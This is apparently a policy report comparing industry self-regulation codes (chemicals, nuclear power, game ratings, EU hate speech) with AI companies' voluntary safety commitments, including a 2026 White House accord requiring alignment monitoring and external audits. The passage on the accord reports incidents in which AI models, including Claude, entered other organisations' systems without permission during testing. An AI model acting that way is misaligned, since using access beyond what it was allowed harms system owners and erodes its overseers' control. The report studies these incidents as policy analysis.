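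In 2002, the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, approved a requirement for independent certification. Government regulation had caught up with much of the association's code, and some members had begun to distance themselves from the code, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). From 2005, every member needed an independent auditor to certify its management system, and had to renew the certificate every three years.

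Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They compared the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at plants outside the code. They found no statistically discernible average effect, and several methods of correcting for self-selection gave the same result.

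Earlier results had looked better, and in 2014 Li and colleagues cited a preliminary version of the emissions study as evidence that certification had worked. Such estimates can mislead if they compare reductions in pounds, because members' plants are larger. In the data Li and colleagues used, the average member's plant released about 164,000 pounds of listed chemicals into the air each year, compared with 67,000 pounds at other plants. If both cut their emissions by 10 percent, the member's plant removes more than twice as many pounds, and someone comparing pounds may wrongly credit the auditors with the difference.

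The evidence on accidents is also disappointing, but much less certain. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect. Their 2014 draft used a larger sample, but it contained only 150 accidents in 16 years, too few to reveal much. Members' plants had 32 in the ten years before certification and 23 in the six years after, so their yearly average rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.8. The average at other plants hardly changed.

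The draft's main estimate is that certification raised a plant's yearly chance of an accident by 0.09 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.27. The plausible range runs from a fall of about 0.44 points to a rise of about 0.62. Members' plants had an average yearly chance of 0.81 percent, so certification could have halved their accidents without the study detecting it. The researchers also had to guess which companies were members between 2002 and 2004, because the association refused to tell them despite repeated requests.

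Li and colleagues suggest that certification added little because companies already had good reasons to prevent accidents. That wouldn't explain the result for pollution, where there was more room for improvement. A likelier explanation there is that the auditors certified procedures rather than results. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes an earlier, optional form of verification in which a team confirmed that a company had a documented plan for chemical transport accidents but didn't evaluate whether the plan was effective.

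Outside audits sometimes work. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which plants certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, improved their environmental performance. Companies choose whether to seek that certificate, whereas Responsible Care required all its members to get one, including companies that may have wanted the certificate but not the improvements.

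The association still presents the programme as a success. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) lists more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004 and a 24 percent fall in members' most serious process safety events since 2017. But without figures for non-members, nobody can say how much of that fall would have happened without the programme.

### Inspectors from the next power station

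The American nuclear industry has a stronger claim to successful self-regulation. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. By December, the country's reactor operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects their plants and sets standards above the legal minimum.

An INPO inspection team has about 20 people. Roughly a third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one visit. They spend two weeks analysing data from the plant, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing and reviewing their report. INPO inspects each site about every two years. Because many of the inspectors run reactors themselves, they know where a colleague might cut corners, and they bring good practices back to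 their own plants.

The institute gives each plant a numerical grade, according to a presentation by James Ellis, its former chief executive. The grades are confidential, but the companies' chief executives see them. At an annual conference, they attend a closed session where the plants are ranked from best to worst, Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* reports. Attendance at the meeting on plant evaluations is compulsory, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, who chaired a large electricity company, said there that he always knew what was going on at its Cook nuclear station, but was less clear about two of the company's coal-fired units.

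A poor grade also raises a plant's insurance costs. Wallace, in slides for a Washington think tank, adds that pressure from the institute can lead to changes in senior management or even a plant shutdown. After some members challenged the institute's authority in its first five years, senior executives conducted a review and strengthened that authority.

Ranking alone can't explain why this system can enforce its standards. Nash reports that the chemical association also decided in 2000 to rank its 191 members on parts of Responsible Care and circulate the list among them. But a company near the bottom could leave the association and keep making chemicals, and some reportedly did resign under pressure to improve. A nuclear operator would still have to explain a low ranking to its insurers and to a government regulator that could shut it down.

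That regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and people disagree about how much the institute's success depends on it. Claims Journal credits the chief executives and the harsh but private peer reviews rather than federal authority. The best-known account, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, describes self-regulation in the industry as a surprising success. Its title refers to the operators' belief that an accident at any plant could ruin them all. But according to Li and colleagues, Rees also argued that the threat of government sanctions made this success possible.

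Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, supports Rees on this point. The institute had criticised its management for years with little effect. In March 1987, the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then took its criticisms to the owner's board, and the company's two most senior executives left in 1988. The institute's private criticism had much more effect once the plant was closed and earning nothing.

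The institute's record is impressive, but its own effect is hard to isolate. The United States has had no accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since 1979. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites 1998 research from MIT which found that the institute's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to one of the institute's executives, so operators gain directly from many of the improvements. But every American operator belongs to the institute, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC was changing its rules over the same years.

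Critics point to plants whose decline the institute failed to correct. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer and safety campaigner, argues that a plant must fall below the institute's standards before it falls below the NRC's lower ones, so the institute would correct the decline in time if its enforcement worked. He names eight plants, including Davis-Besse and Morris's Cook station, as proof that the institute "has failed repeatedly".

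This argument shows that the institute can fail, but not how often, because the plants it turned round in time would not be on such a list. Lochbaum accepts that nuclear plants' performance had improved, and credits both the industry and the NRC. The NRC did no better than the institute at Davis-Besse. It had put the plant in its top category just before the damage came to light, according to a report by the consultancy StoneTurn (2011).

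Two sets of inspectors can also be tempted to rely on each other. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a critique by a government watchdog group, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". More recently, Camacho reports, the NRC's chair has defended plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If Rees was right about the threat of sanctions, fewer government inspections could weaken the private ones as well.

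The institute is also having trouble recruiting newcomers. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined the institute's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, said it was too early to commit and that a system built around large reactors might not suit small ones. Most of these companies have never run a reactor, so they haven't yet seen the savings that established operators get from membership. Insurers may persuade them to join, since they use the institute's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

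### Game ratings and undercover shoppers

Reactors have little in common with chatbots, but two codes for content are more like usage policies. After the US Senate held hearings on violent video games in 1993, the industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board. The board rates games by age, and an M rating means a game is suitable for people aged 17 and over. Shops promise not to sell M-rated games to children, though no federal law stops them.

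The Federal Trade Commission tested this promise by sending unaccompanied teenagers aged 13 to 16 into shops across the country. In 2000, 85 percent of them bought an M-rated game. The figure fell to 42 percent in 2006, 20 percent in 2008, and 13 percent in the surveys the agency published in 2011 and 2013.

The teenagers also tried to buy other products, including music with a warning about explicit lyrics, which allows a rough comparison. In 2000, they bought the music as easily as M-rated games, and in the 2013 results 47 percent could still buy it. Both kinds of shop faced the same shoppers and much the same bad publicity, so testing alone probably doesn't explain the improvement in games. Games had clear age ratings and were sold by large chains that had publicly promised to check ages, whereas the label on music is only a warning to parents and names no age.

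Penalties and the threat of legislation also backed the games industry's code. The ratings board can fine publishers that hide content from it, and the main console makers and large retailers refuse unrated games. After players found a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* in 2005, the board changed the game's rating to adults only and major chains took it off their shelves. Several states tried to ban sales of violent games to minors, until the Supreme Court struck down California's law on free speech grounds in 2011. Most of the improvement had happened by then, and the surveys published in 2013 showed no reversal.

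An undercover shopper tests whether the shop does exactly what it promised, without the cashier knowing. Campaigners ran a similar test on Responsible Care in 1992, when they phoned 192 plants with nine questions about policies that members were supposed to make public. Based on the figures in Li and colleagues, only about one plant in ten answered all nine.

The method only works where the tester can pose as an ordinary customer. It showed who sold games to children, but not whether the ratings were right. The hidden scene in *San Andreas* became known only because players had examined the game's code. Test purchases in stores also cover less of the market now that so many people download games.

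### The European hate speech code

In May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed a code of conduct on illegal hate speech with the European Commission. They promised to review the majority of valid complaints within 24 hours and to remove illegal posts where necessary. Over several weeks, organisations across the European Union tested this by reporting posts they considered illegal and recording what the companies did. The Commission published the results.

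| Results published | Complaints assessed within 24 hours | Reported posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| 2022 | 64% | 64% |

The early improvement came quickly, while governments were threatening to act. The Commission had warned that it might legislate, and in June 2017 Germany passed a law with fines of up to €50 million for large platforms that systematically mishandled complaints. Since the public tests and the threats came at the same time, no one can tell from the figures which mattered more.

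The companies later got much slower, even though they were still publicly committed to the code and the same kind of test was still running. Nothing in the code penalised them for this. The central promise was also so weak that none of them had clearly broken it, because 64 percent is still a majority.

The removal figures need more caution than the speed figures. The organisations chose which posts to report, and both the posts and the participating platforms changed from year to year. A removal also isn't always a success, since a reported post might have been offensive but legal. A company that deleted everything would have received a perfect score, just as a model that refuses every request would on a refusal benchmark with no harmless requests.

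The European Union then backed the code with law. Its Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, requires them to deal with complaints about illegal content and allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. In January 2025, the Commission brought a revised code under the act. The companies now promise to review at least two-thirds of the monitors' complaints within 24 hours, a target that the 2022 result would have narrowly missed. Joining is still voluntary, but the act requires the largest platforms to undergo yearly independent audits, which also cover their commitments under the code.

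### Promises made under inspection

These cases suggest that a regulator can make private promises more reliable, but a handful of well-known codes isn't enough to establish it. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested the idea on a much larger sample in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), using American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of the plants had promised to police themselves under the Audit Policy, the EPA's leniency scheme for companies that report their own violations.

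Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor compliance record were also significantly less likely to keep it.

The first two findings are compatible because a company that expects inspectors anyway has little to gain from an empty promise, while one that promises in order to make a specific threat go away gets what it wanted as soon as it signs. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on companies' wish to do the right thing but can't replace enforcement based on deterrence.

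Their study is limited because companies chose whether to use the Audit Policy, and plants that attract many inspectors may differ from others in ways that aren't in the data. Like the research on Responsible Care, it also provides no direct evidence about an industry without inspectors.

### Six conditions, and how AI companies compare

The table sets the four codes with an outside check beside the AI companies' own promises in the United States.

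| Condition | Nuclear institute | Game ratings | EU hate speech code, to 2022 | Responsible Care from 2005 | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | Partly: few leading developers, but many open models |
| Shared fate | Yes, very strong | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Measurable results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not what auditors certified | For refusals, not for treatment of customers |
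| Outside tester | Other operators and the NRC | Undercover shoppers | Outside organisations | Hired auditors | For refusals; auditors promised under the 2026 accord |
| Penalty | Insurance costs, pressure on executives | Fines, loss of shelf space | Bad publicity | Loss of membership, never used | Mostly bad publicity |
| Regulator in reserve | Yes, with power to close plants | Threat of new laws | Threat of new laws | Yes, for the underlying pollution and accidents | Limited: general consumer protection law |

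No single condition separates the successes from the failures. The chemical industry had a regulator that could step in and the hate speech code had outside testers, but neither was enough. The nuclear industry met all six conditions at once, so we can't tell from its record which ones were necessary. The games industry is the most encouraging precedent for AI companies because it made a large and lasting improvement without a dedicated regulator. But its promise was unusually easy to test, and shops lost little by refusing to sell to underage customers.

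Outsiders can already test AI companies' refusals much as undercover shoppers tested those shops. They can send each company's model requests it is supposed to refuse, repeat the test every few months and publish the results by company. They can't use this method to check how a company treats paying customers who break its rules.

The nuclear model would be harder to copy. When the institute began, most American electricity companies had a monopoly in their own area, so an operator lost no customers by letting another company's engineers examine its control room. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods, so peer inspection is much less attractive to them. Shared fate is also weaker for everyday misuse, since many fake hotel reviews would embarrass an AI company without threatening its rivals' survival. The precedent therefore fits safety frameworks, which deal with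 catastrophic risks, better than it fits most rules in a usage policy.

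## Have AI companies kept the promises they made together?

Leading AI companies made joint promises to the White House in July 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. The evidence is most detailed for the 2023 promises, because researchers have scored every signer on each one.

### Eight promises from 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, signed in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

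The companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous abilities, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They promised to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals the weights has the model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

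The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) presented these promises as a stopgap that the companies intended to keep until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. No one was assigned to check whether the companies kept them, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

The promises also covered few models at first. The July version applied only to models more powerful than every model then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that trailed the leaders could have released several new models that the promises didn't cover. The September version closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best.

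### Thirty yes-or-no questions

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, the three indicators for the promise to guard model weights are whether the company describes how it protects the weights from hackers, whether it has a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and whether it limits which employees can reach the weights.

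The researchers scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores. They excluded leaks and news reports, and gave a company a point if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

Two researchers from the same team scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76 percent. The whole team discussed the rest. Since about half the answers were yes, the two would have agreed about half the time by chance, so 76 percent is not very high. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the pledge's vague wording, such as the promise of "protecting children".

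The average score was 52 percent, though the paper also gives 53 and 54 in places, and the individual scores average 52.5. OpenAI came top with 83 percent, or 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three. The paper is inconsistent here too, with the average listed as 22.9 percent in one place, but only 17 percent fits the individual results.

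### Why the first signers did better

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September. The two extra months can't explain much of the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the first group's ordinary business practices already resembled those in the pledge.

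The commitments suited some signers better than others. All 16 companies promised to protect their model weights, but that promise has little relevance to a company that mostly builds on other developers' models. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend writing separate commitments for companies with different roles.

Membership of a trade association may also have helped. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes technical reports partly to help its members meet voluntary commitments. Members may have shared know-how, as some sociologists expect companies to do under codes without penalties. But the Forum's members are also among the largest and richest developers, and they had all signed in July, so we can't tell from the scores which of these explains the result. Inflection, the only July signer outside the Forum, scored 37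 percent, below the September average. That suggests signing early didn't do much by itself, although one company is weak evidence.

### What a score from public documents can show

A company earned a point if it had published something that satisfied the researchers, and a zero if they found nothing good enough. A zero could mean that the company broke its promise, or that it kept the promise and told nobody. Apart from the promise to report publicly, the companies had never agreed to publish proof, and a company might have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. An average of 52 percent therefore doesn't mean that the companies broke 48 percent of their promises.

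Companies can also score better than their conduct warrants. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting the sexual exploitation of children there. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the same company did something that worked against it. The average score for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92 percent, the highest for any promise, but half the companies got full marks because they made no models that produce sound or images. The other eight averaged 84 percent.

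The scores also don't show whether the pledge changed any company's conduct. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members, but this study scored only signers. A company that would have hired red-teamers anyway got the same point as one that hired them because of the pledge.

Even so, the scores are more informative than the companies' own accounts. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, which anyone could already read. Salesforce took credit for a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic's account is better because it lists each voluntary commitment on a web page beside the actions the company has taken, so readers can at least dispute whether those actions fulfill the commitment.

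### The promises companies kept most often

The table gives Wang and colleagues' counts of companies with public evidence for some of the indicators. The last column is an interpretation, since they mention market forces only in connection with reporting what models can do.

| Promise | Companies, out of 16 | Likely commercial reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 | Strong: it advertises the product |
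| Belong to a forum for sharing information | 16 | Weak, but joining costs little |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 | Moderate: it puts responsibility on customers |
| Share information with other companies | 9 | Mixed: warnings help rivals too |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 | Weak |
| Red-team for every risk the pledge lists | 2 | Mixed: it prevents scandals but costs money |
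| Give trust and safety teams resources or authority | 2 | Mixed: these teams can delay a launch |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 | Strong, but there is reason to keep it quiet |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 | Weak |

Most of this fits the idea that companies keep a promise when doing so benefits them or takes little effort. Every company reported what its models could do, which it would have wanted to do without a pledge. They all also earned the point for joining a forum by belonging to a consortium run by a government institute, but only seven could show that they belonged to a forum that disclosed risks.

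The insider threat programme is the exception. Model weights are very expensive to produce, so a company that owns them has a strong reason to watch for theft by its staff. It is hard to believe that only Anthropic did this, and the other companies probably just didn't disclose it. A study of public documents can miss promises that companies have good reason to keep but little reason to publicise.

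Bug bounties make a fairer test. They only work if people know about them, so a company that has published nothing about one probably doesn't have one. Companies averaged only 34 percent on the promise to reward outside reports, and eight scored zero. Wang and colleagues found this surprising. They cite earlier research in which companies' rules on bounties and independent testing were unclear and some researchers had reason to fear legal action. A company that offers a bounty bears the expense and embarrassment of having outsiders find its mistakes, while much of the benefit goes to other people.

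Commercial interest explains much of the record, though less than the table might suggest at first. The best evidence for it is that companies readily described their products but were slower to invite outsiders to criticise them.

### Seoul and other scorecards

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. The signers included several of the White House signers, xAI, and companies from outside the United States such as Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu. They promised to manage risks better, to be accountable for developing AI safely, and to be open enough with outsiders. The pledge centers on safety frameworks.

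An outsider can easily check whether a company has published a framework, but checking whether the company follows it is much harder, for example when a worrying test result arrives a week before a launch. A count of published frameworks would therefore be about as informative as the certificates under Responsible Care, which confirmed that a company had a procedure.

Another scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, uses 100 indicators to score developers on how open they are about the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and its use. Similar studies have compared companies' practices with a draft of the European Union's AI Act, British government recommendations, and an American risk management standard. According to Wang and colleagues, these studies almost always find large differences between companies, and all of them are also limited by how little outsiders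 can see. The studies' agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Bommasani and Klyman, who helped score the White House promises, also worked on the transparency index and the comparison with the draft AI Act.

A year after the 2023 pledge, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signers about their progress, and all but Inflection replied. The magazine found more progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research than on sharing information and rewarding outside reports. This broadly matches the later scores, though the replies were brief and self-reported.

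Scorecards might still influence companies by embarrassing those that lag behind. Ranking Digital Rights has scored technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights since 2015. A study of its 2018 index, based on internal documents and interviews with representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, found that the index gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information. That could plausibly lead companies to behave better, but only if someone takes up the campaign.

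### The text of the 2026 accord

The 2026 accord, which has one page of text and one page for signatures, replaces the long list of promises from 2023 with a system of checks. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, but the White House also calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026).

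Trump signed the accord with Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Amazon and Microsoft had signed both earlier pledges but did not sign this one. Judging by the 2023 scores, this doesn't look like adverse selection, because the five accord signers that Wang and colleagues scored averaged 71 percent, while Amazon and Microsoft averaged 70 percent.

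The accord asks each company for four layers of controls and audits. The company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team must make sure these controls work, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" must assess whether they do. An independent committee of the board of directors must then receive reports from everyone involved and ensure the company fixes any problems.

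Companies must also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that this wording followed a series of accidents. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission during testing, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

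The accord is a real improvement on the 2023 pledge, which didn't require anyone to check anything. But the pledge committed companies to report publicly on their models, whereas the accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the results. Anyone repeating the 2023 scoring in future could therefore find out whether each company had hired an auditor, but not what the auditor found.

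The accord also covers a narrower set of subjects. It deals with dangerous capabilities and models that misbehave, which are matters for a safety framework. It doesn't name fake reviews, surveillance or the other everyday subjects of a usage policy.

### Dates, but no penalties

The accord the companies signed in September set no deadlines or penalties and named no auditors. In October, the White House set its AI task force to work under a formal charter (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). The task force met the six companies on 3 December, and they agreed on deadlines.

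By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board committees is weaker, as the companies "will aim to" have them meet by the end of January, according to a Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

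The auditors are due a month before the standards, which is a little odd. The standards are also internal, so a company could adopt lenient ones and pass its audit easily. And the companies and the government have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report relaying the news site Semafor. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

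Nine weeks after signing, the companies were still agreeing on when to hire auditors, so there were no audit findings to judge the accord by. Judging by the 2023 record, they will probably meet the December dates, because forming a team and hiring an auditor are easy to announce and make a company look responsible. Keeping the accord will be harder when an auditor reports that a control has failed and fixing it would delay a valuable product.

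### What supporters and critics expect

Trump's main argument for self-policing was that frontier models are too complex for outsiders. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He praised what the companies had already done and expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who used AI for harm. His argument is in tension with the accord. Outsiders who can't understand a model well enough to regulate it will struggle to audit it, and if they can audit it, complexity is a weaker reason for leaving the rules to the companies.

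The signers expressed different hopes for the accord. Huang argued that safety and innovation don't conflict, because companies can build technology that makes AI both safer and more capable, and because safety earns customers' trust. His argument is plausible for failures that customers would notice, such as a model hacking their systems. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated it more as an achievement, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility", as Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

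Outsiders' approval was more qualified. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. One such question is who may call themselves an AI auditor. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a professional auditor asks for rules on this.

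Critics doubt that checks will matter while the companies' incentives remain the same. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a research institute on technology and society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. He said the American people bear the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcement, and describes the accord as a stopgap while Congress remains deadlocked and Trump opposes new legislation. The accord allows for its measures to become law later.

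Critics gained a concrete example on the day of the signing, when the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. If so, OpenAI already had employees who could see the danger but lacked the power to make anyone act. The accord calls for companies to "empower" their internal teams and makes a board committee responsible for seeing that problems get fixed. Whether that would have been enough depends on how willing the committee is to overrule the chief executive, and no outside body can force it to.

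## What happens to a policy when rivals or large customers push against it?

American distillers voluntarily kept their advertisements off television for 48 years. One large company broke the ban in 1996, and the industry abandoned it the same year.

### The distillers' ban

The ban began with radio in 1936, soon after Prohibition ended. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*, a spokeswoman for DISCUS, the distillers' trade association, said the companies offered to stay off the air because they were grateful to have their licences back and unsure of their political position. They extended the ban to television in 1948.

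In March 1996, Seagram advertised its Crown Royal whisky on a cable channel during an equestrian event, and by June it was advertising on an NBC station in Corpus Christi, Texas. Seagram said that the distillers' voluntary ban on television advertising penalised them because beer and wine faced no such limits (Los Angeles Times, *OTHER NEWS*, 1996). Spirits sales had also been falling for 15 years. Seagram was losing ground to brewers and winemakers who had never joined the ban, and it had learned nothing new about how liquor advertisements affect children.

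Domecq Importers broke the ban before Seagram did, advertising a brandy on Spanish-language television over the years with much less controversy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*. An industry can tolerate a small defector because the others lose few sales to it. Once Seagram was on television, every distiller that kept to the ban risked losing customers to a major rival as well as to the brewers. Others soon followed Seagram, and by October most of the association's members reportedly wanted to end the ban, according to the magazine Regulation (1998).

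President Clinton said he was disappointed and urged the industry to keep the ban, but the government had little power to stop the liquor advertisements. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed the stations that carried them but had no authority over liquor advertising, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TV Regulators Are Focusing on Liquor Ads by Seagram*. By April 1998, Seagram's advertisements had run in 51 television markets and 119 radio markets (Los Angeles Times, 1998).

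The big broadcast networks held out against liquor advertising longer than the distillers did. NBC was the first of them to accept it, in December 2001, under a deal with the drinks company Diageo, but it backed out within months, according to RCFP, a press freedom group. NBC could replace Diageo with other advertisers, and its stations needed federal licences, so refusing liquor money cost it less than staying off television cost a distiller.

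The distillers replaced their ban with a much easier rule. DISCUS's *Code of Responsible Practices* (2023) allows broadcast advertisements where at least 73.8 percent of the audience is likely to be 21 or older. If an advertisement breaks the code, a review board "urges" the company to change or withdraw it. DISCUS's *Semi Annual Code Report July 2005 December 2005* (2018) states that members had complied with every decision for decades. That is a good record, but complying with the new code mostly means avoiding programmes with many young viewers, rather than giving up television altogether as the old ban required.

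### Why rivals can't punish a defector

Seagram's competitors could have tried to penalize it for breaking the ban, for example by agreeing not to supply any wholesaler that carried its whisky. But under American antitrust law, an agreement among competitors to cut off another company is a group boycott, which is often illegal whatever its purpose. In 1941, the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers that had boycotted shops selling copies of its members' designs. The guild argued that it was only stopping piracy, but the Court said this didn't entitle it to act as a private government.

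A safety rationale may not protect a policy from antitrust law either. The National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ethics rule against competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the law treats competition as good for the public and doesn't let an industry decide otherwise. The Justice Department later challenged American broadcasters' long-established code over its limits on the amount and format of advertising. After a court ruled against one of those limits in 1982, the broadcasters dropped the entire code, including its ban on liquor advertising.

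An association can usually expel a member legally if membership isn't essential for competing in the market. But expulsion is a weak threat to a member that can do without the association, such as Seagram, which could have sold whisky without DISCUS.

The same limits apply to AI companies. Suppose one signatory of the 2026 accord dismissed its auditor. The others could criticise it publicly, and each could independently decide to stop doing business with it. But if they agreed that Nvidia should stop selling it chips, they would risk an antitrust suit. If developers agreed to train new models more slowly, that would also be risky, because it would limit what they produce. Courts judge many agreements case by case, so some cooperation on safety is probably lawful, but a company's lawyers may advise against agreements whose legality is uncertain.

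### Four promises that AI companies loosened

Several AI companies have weakened a promise when keeping it would have meant losing customers or falling behind rivals. The last column of the table is an interpretation.

| Change | Old wording | New wording | Reason given | Likely pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policy, January 2024 | No "military and warfare" uses | No using the service to "develop or use weapons" | Clearer rules, and room for beneficial national security work | Military customers |
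| Google's AI principles, February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | "Appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law and human rights | Democracies should lead in a global competition over AI | Military customers and rivals |
| OpenAI's safety framework, April 2025 | Safeguards before releasing a dangerous model | The same, but OpenAI "may adjust" them if a rival releases such a model without comparable safeguards | The rival would already have changed the risks | Rivals |
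| Anthropic's safety framework, February 2026 | A commitment to "pause the scaling" of its models if safeguards fell behind | No general commitment to pause alone | Pausing would achieve little if less careful rivals continued | Rivals |

OpenAI's old military ban was broader than it needed to be, since it would have covered an army hospital that wanted help with its rotas. OpenAI said that it was already developing cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and wanted to allow such work. But OpenAI already knew that armies need cybersecurity, so a new customer explains the timing of the change better than new information does. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had also agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones.

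Google adopted its weapons pledge in 2018 under pressure from its own staff, after thousands of them protested against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. When Google dropped the pledge, two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, cited competition between countries. They argued that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. That may be a good reason for the change, but it doesn't show that AI weapons had become safer. Google was also competing with OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both working with defence customers by then.

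OpenAI's framework states in advance when the company might relax its safeguards in response to a rival. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's 2024 framework contained a similar clause. The argument for such clauses is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from one model, restricting another prevents little further harm.

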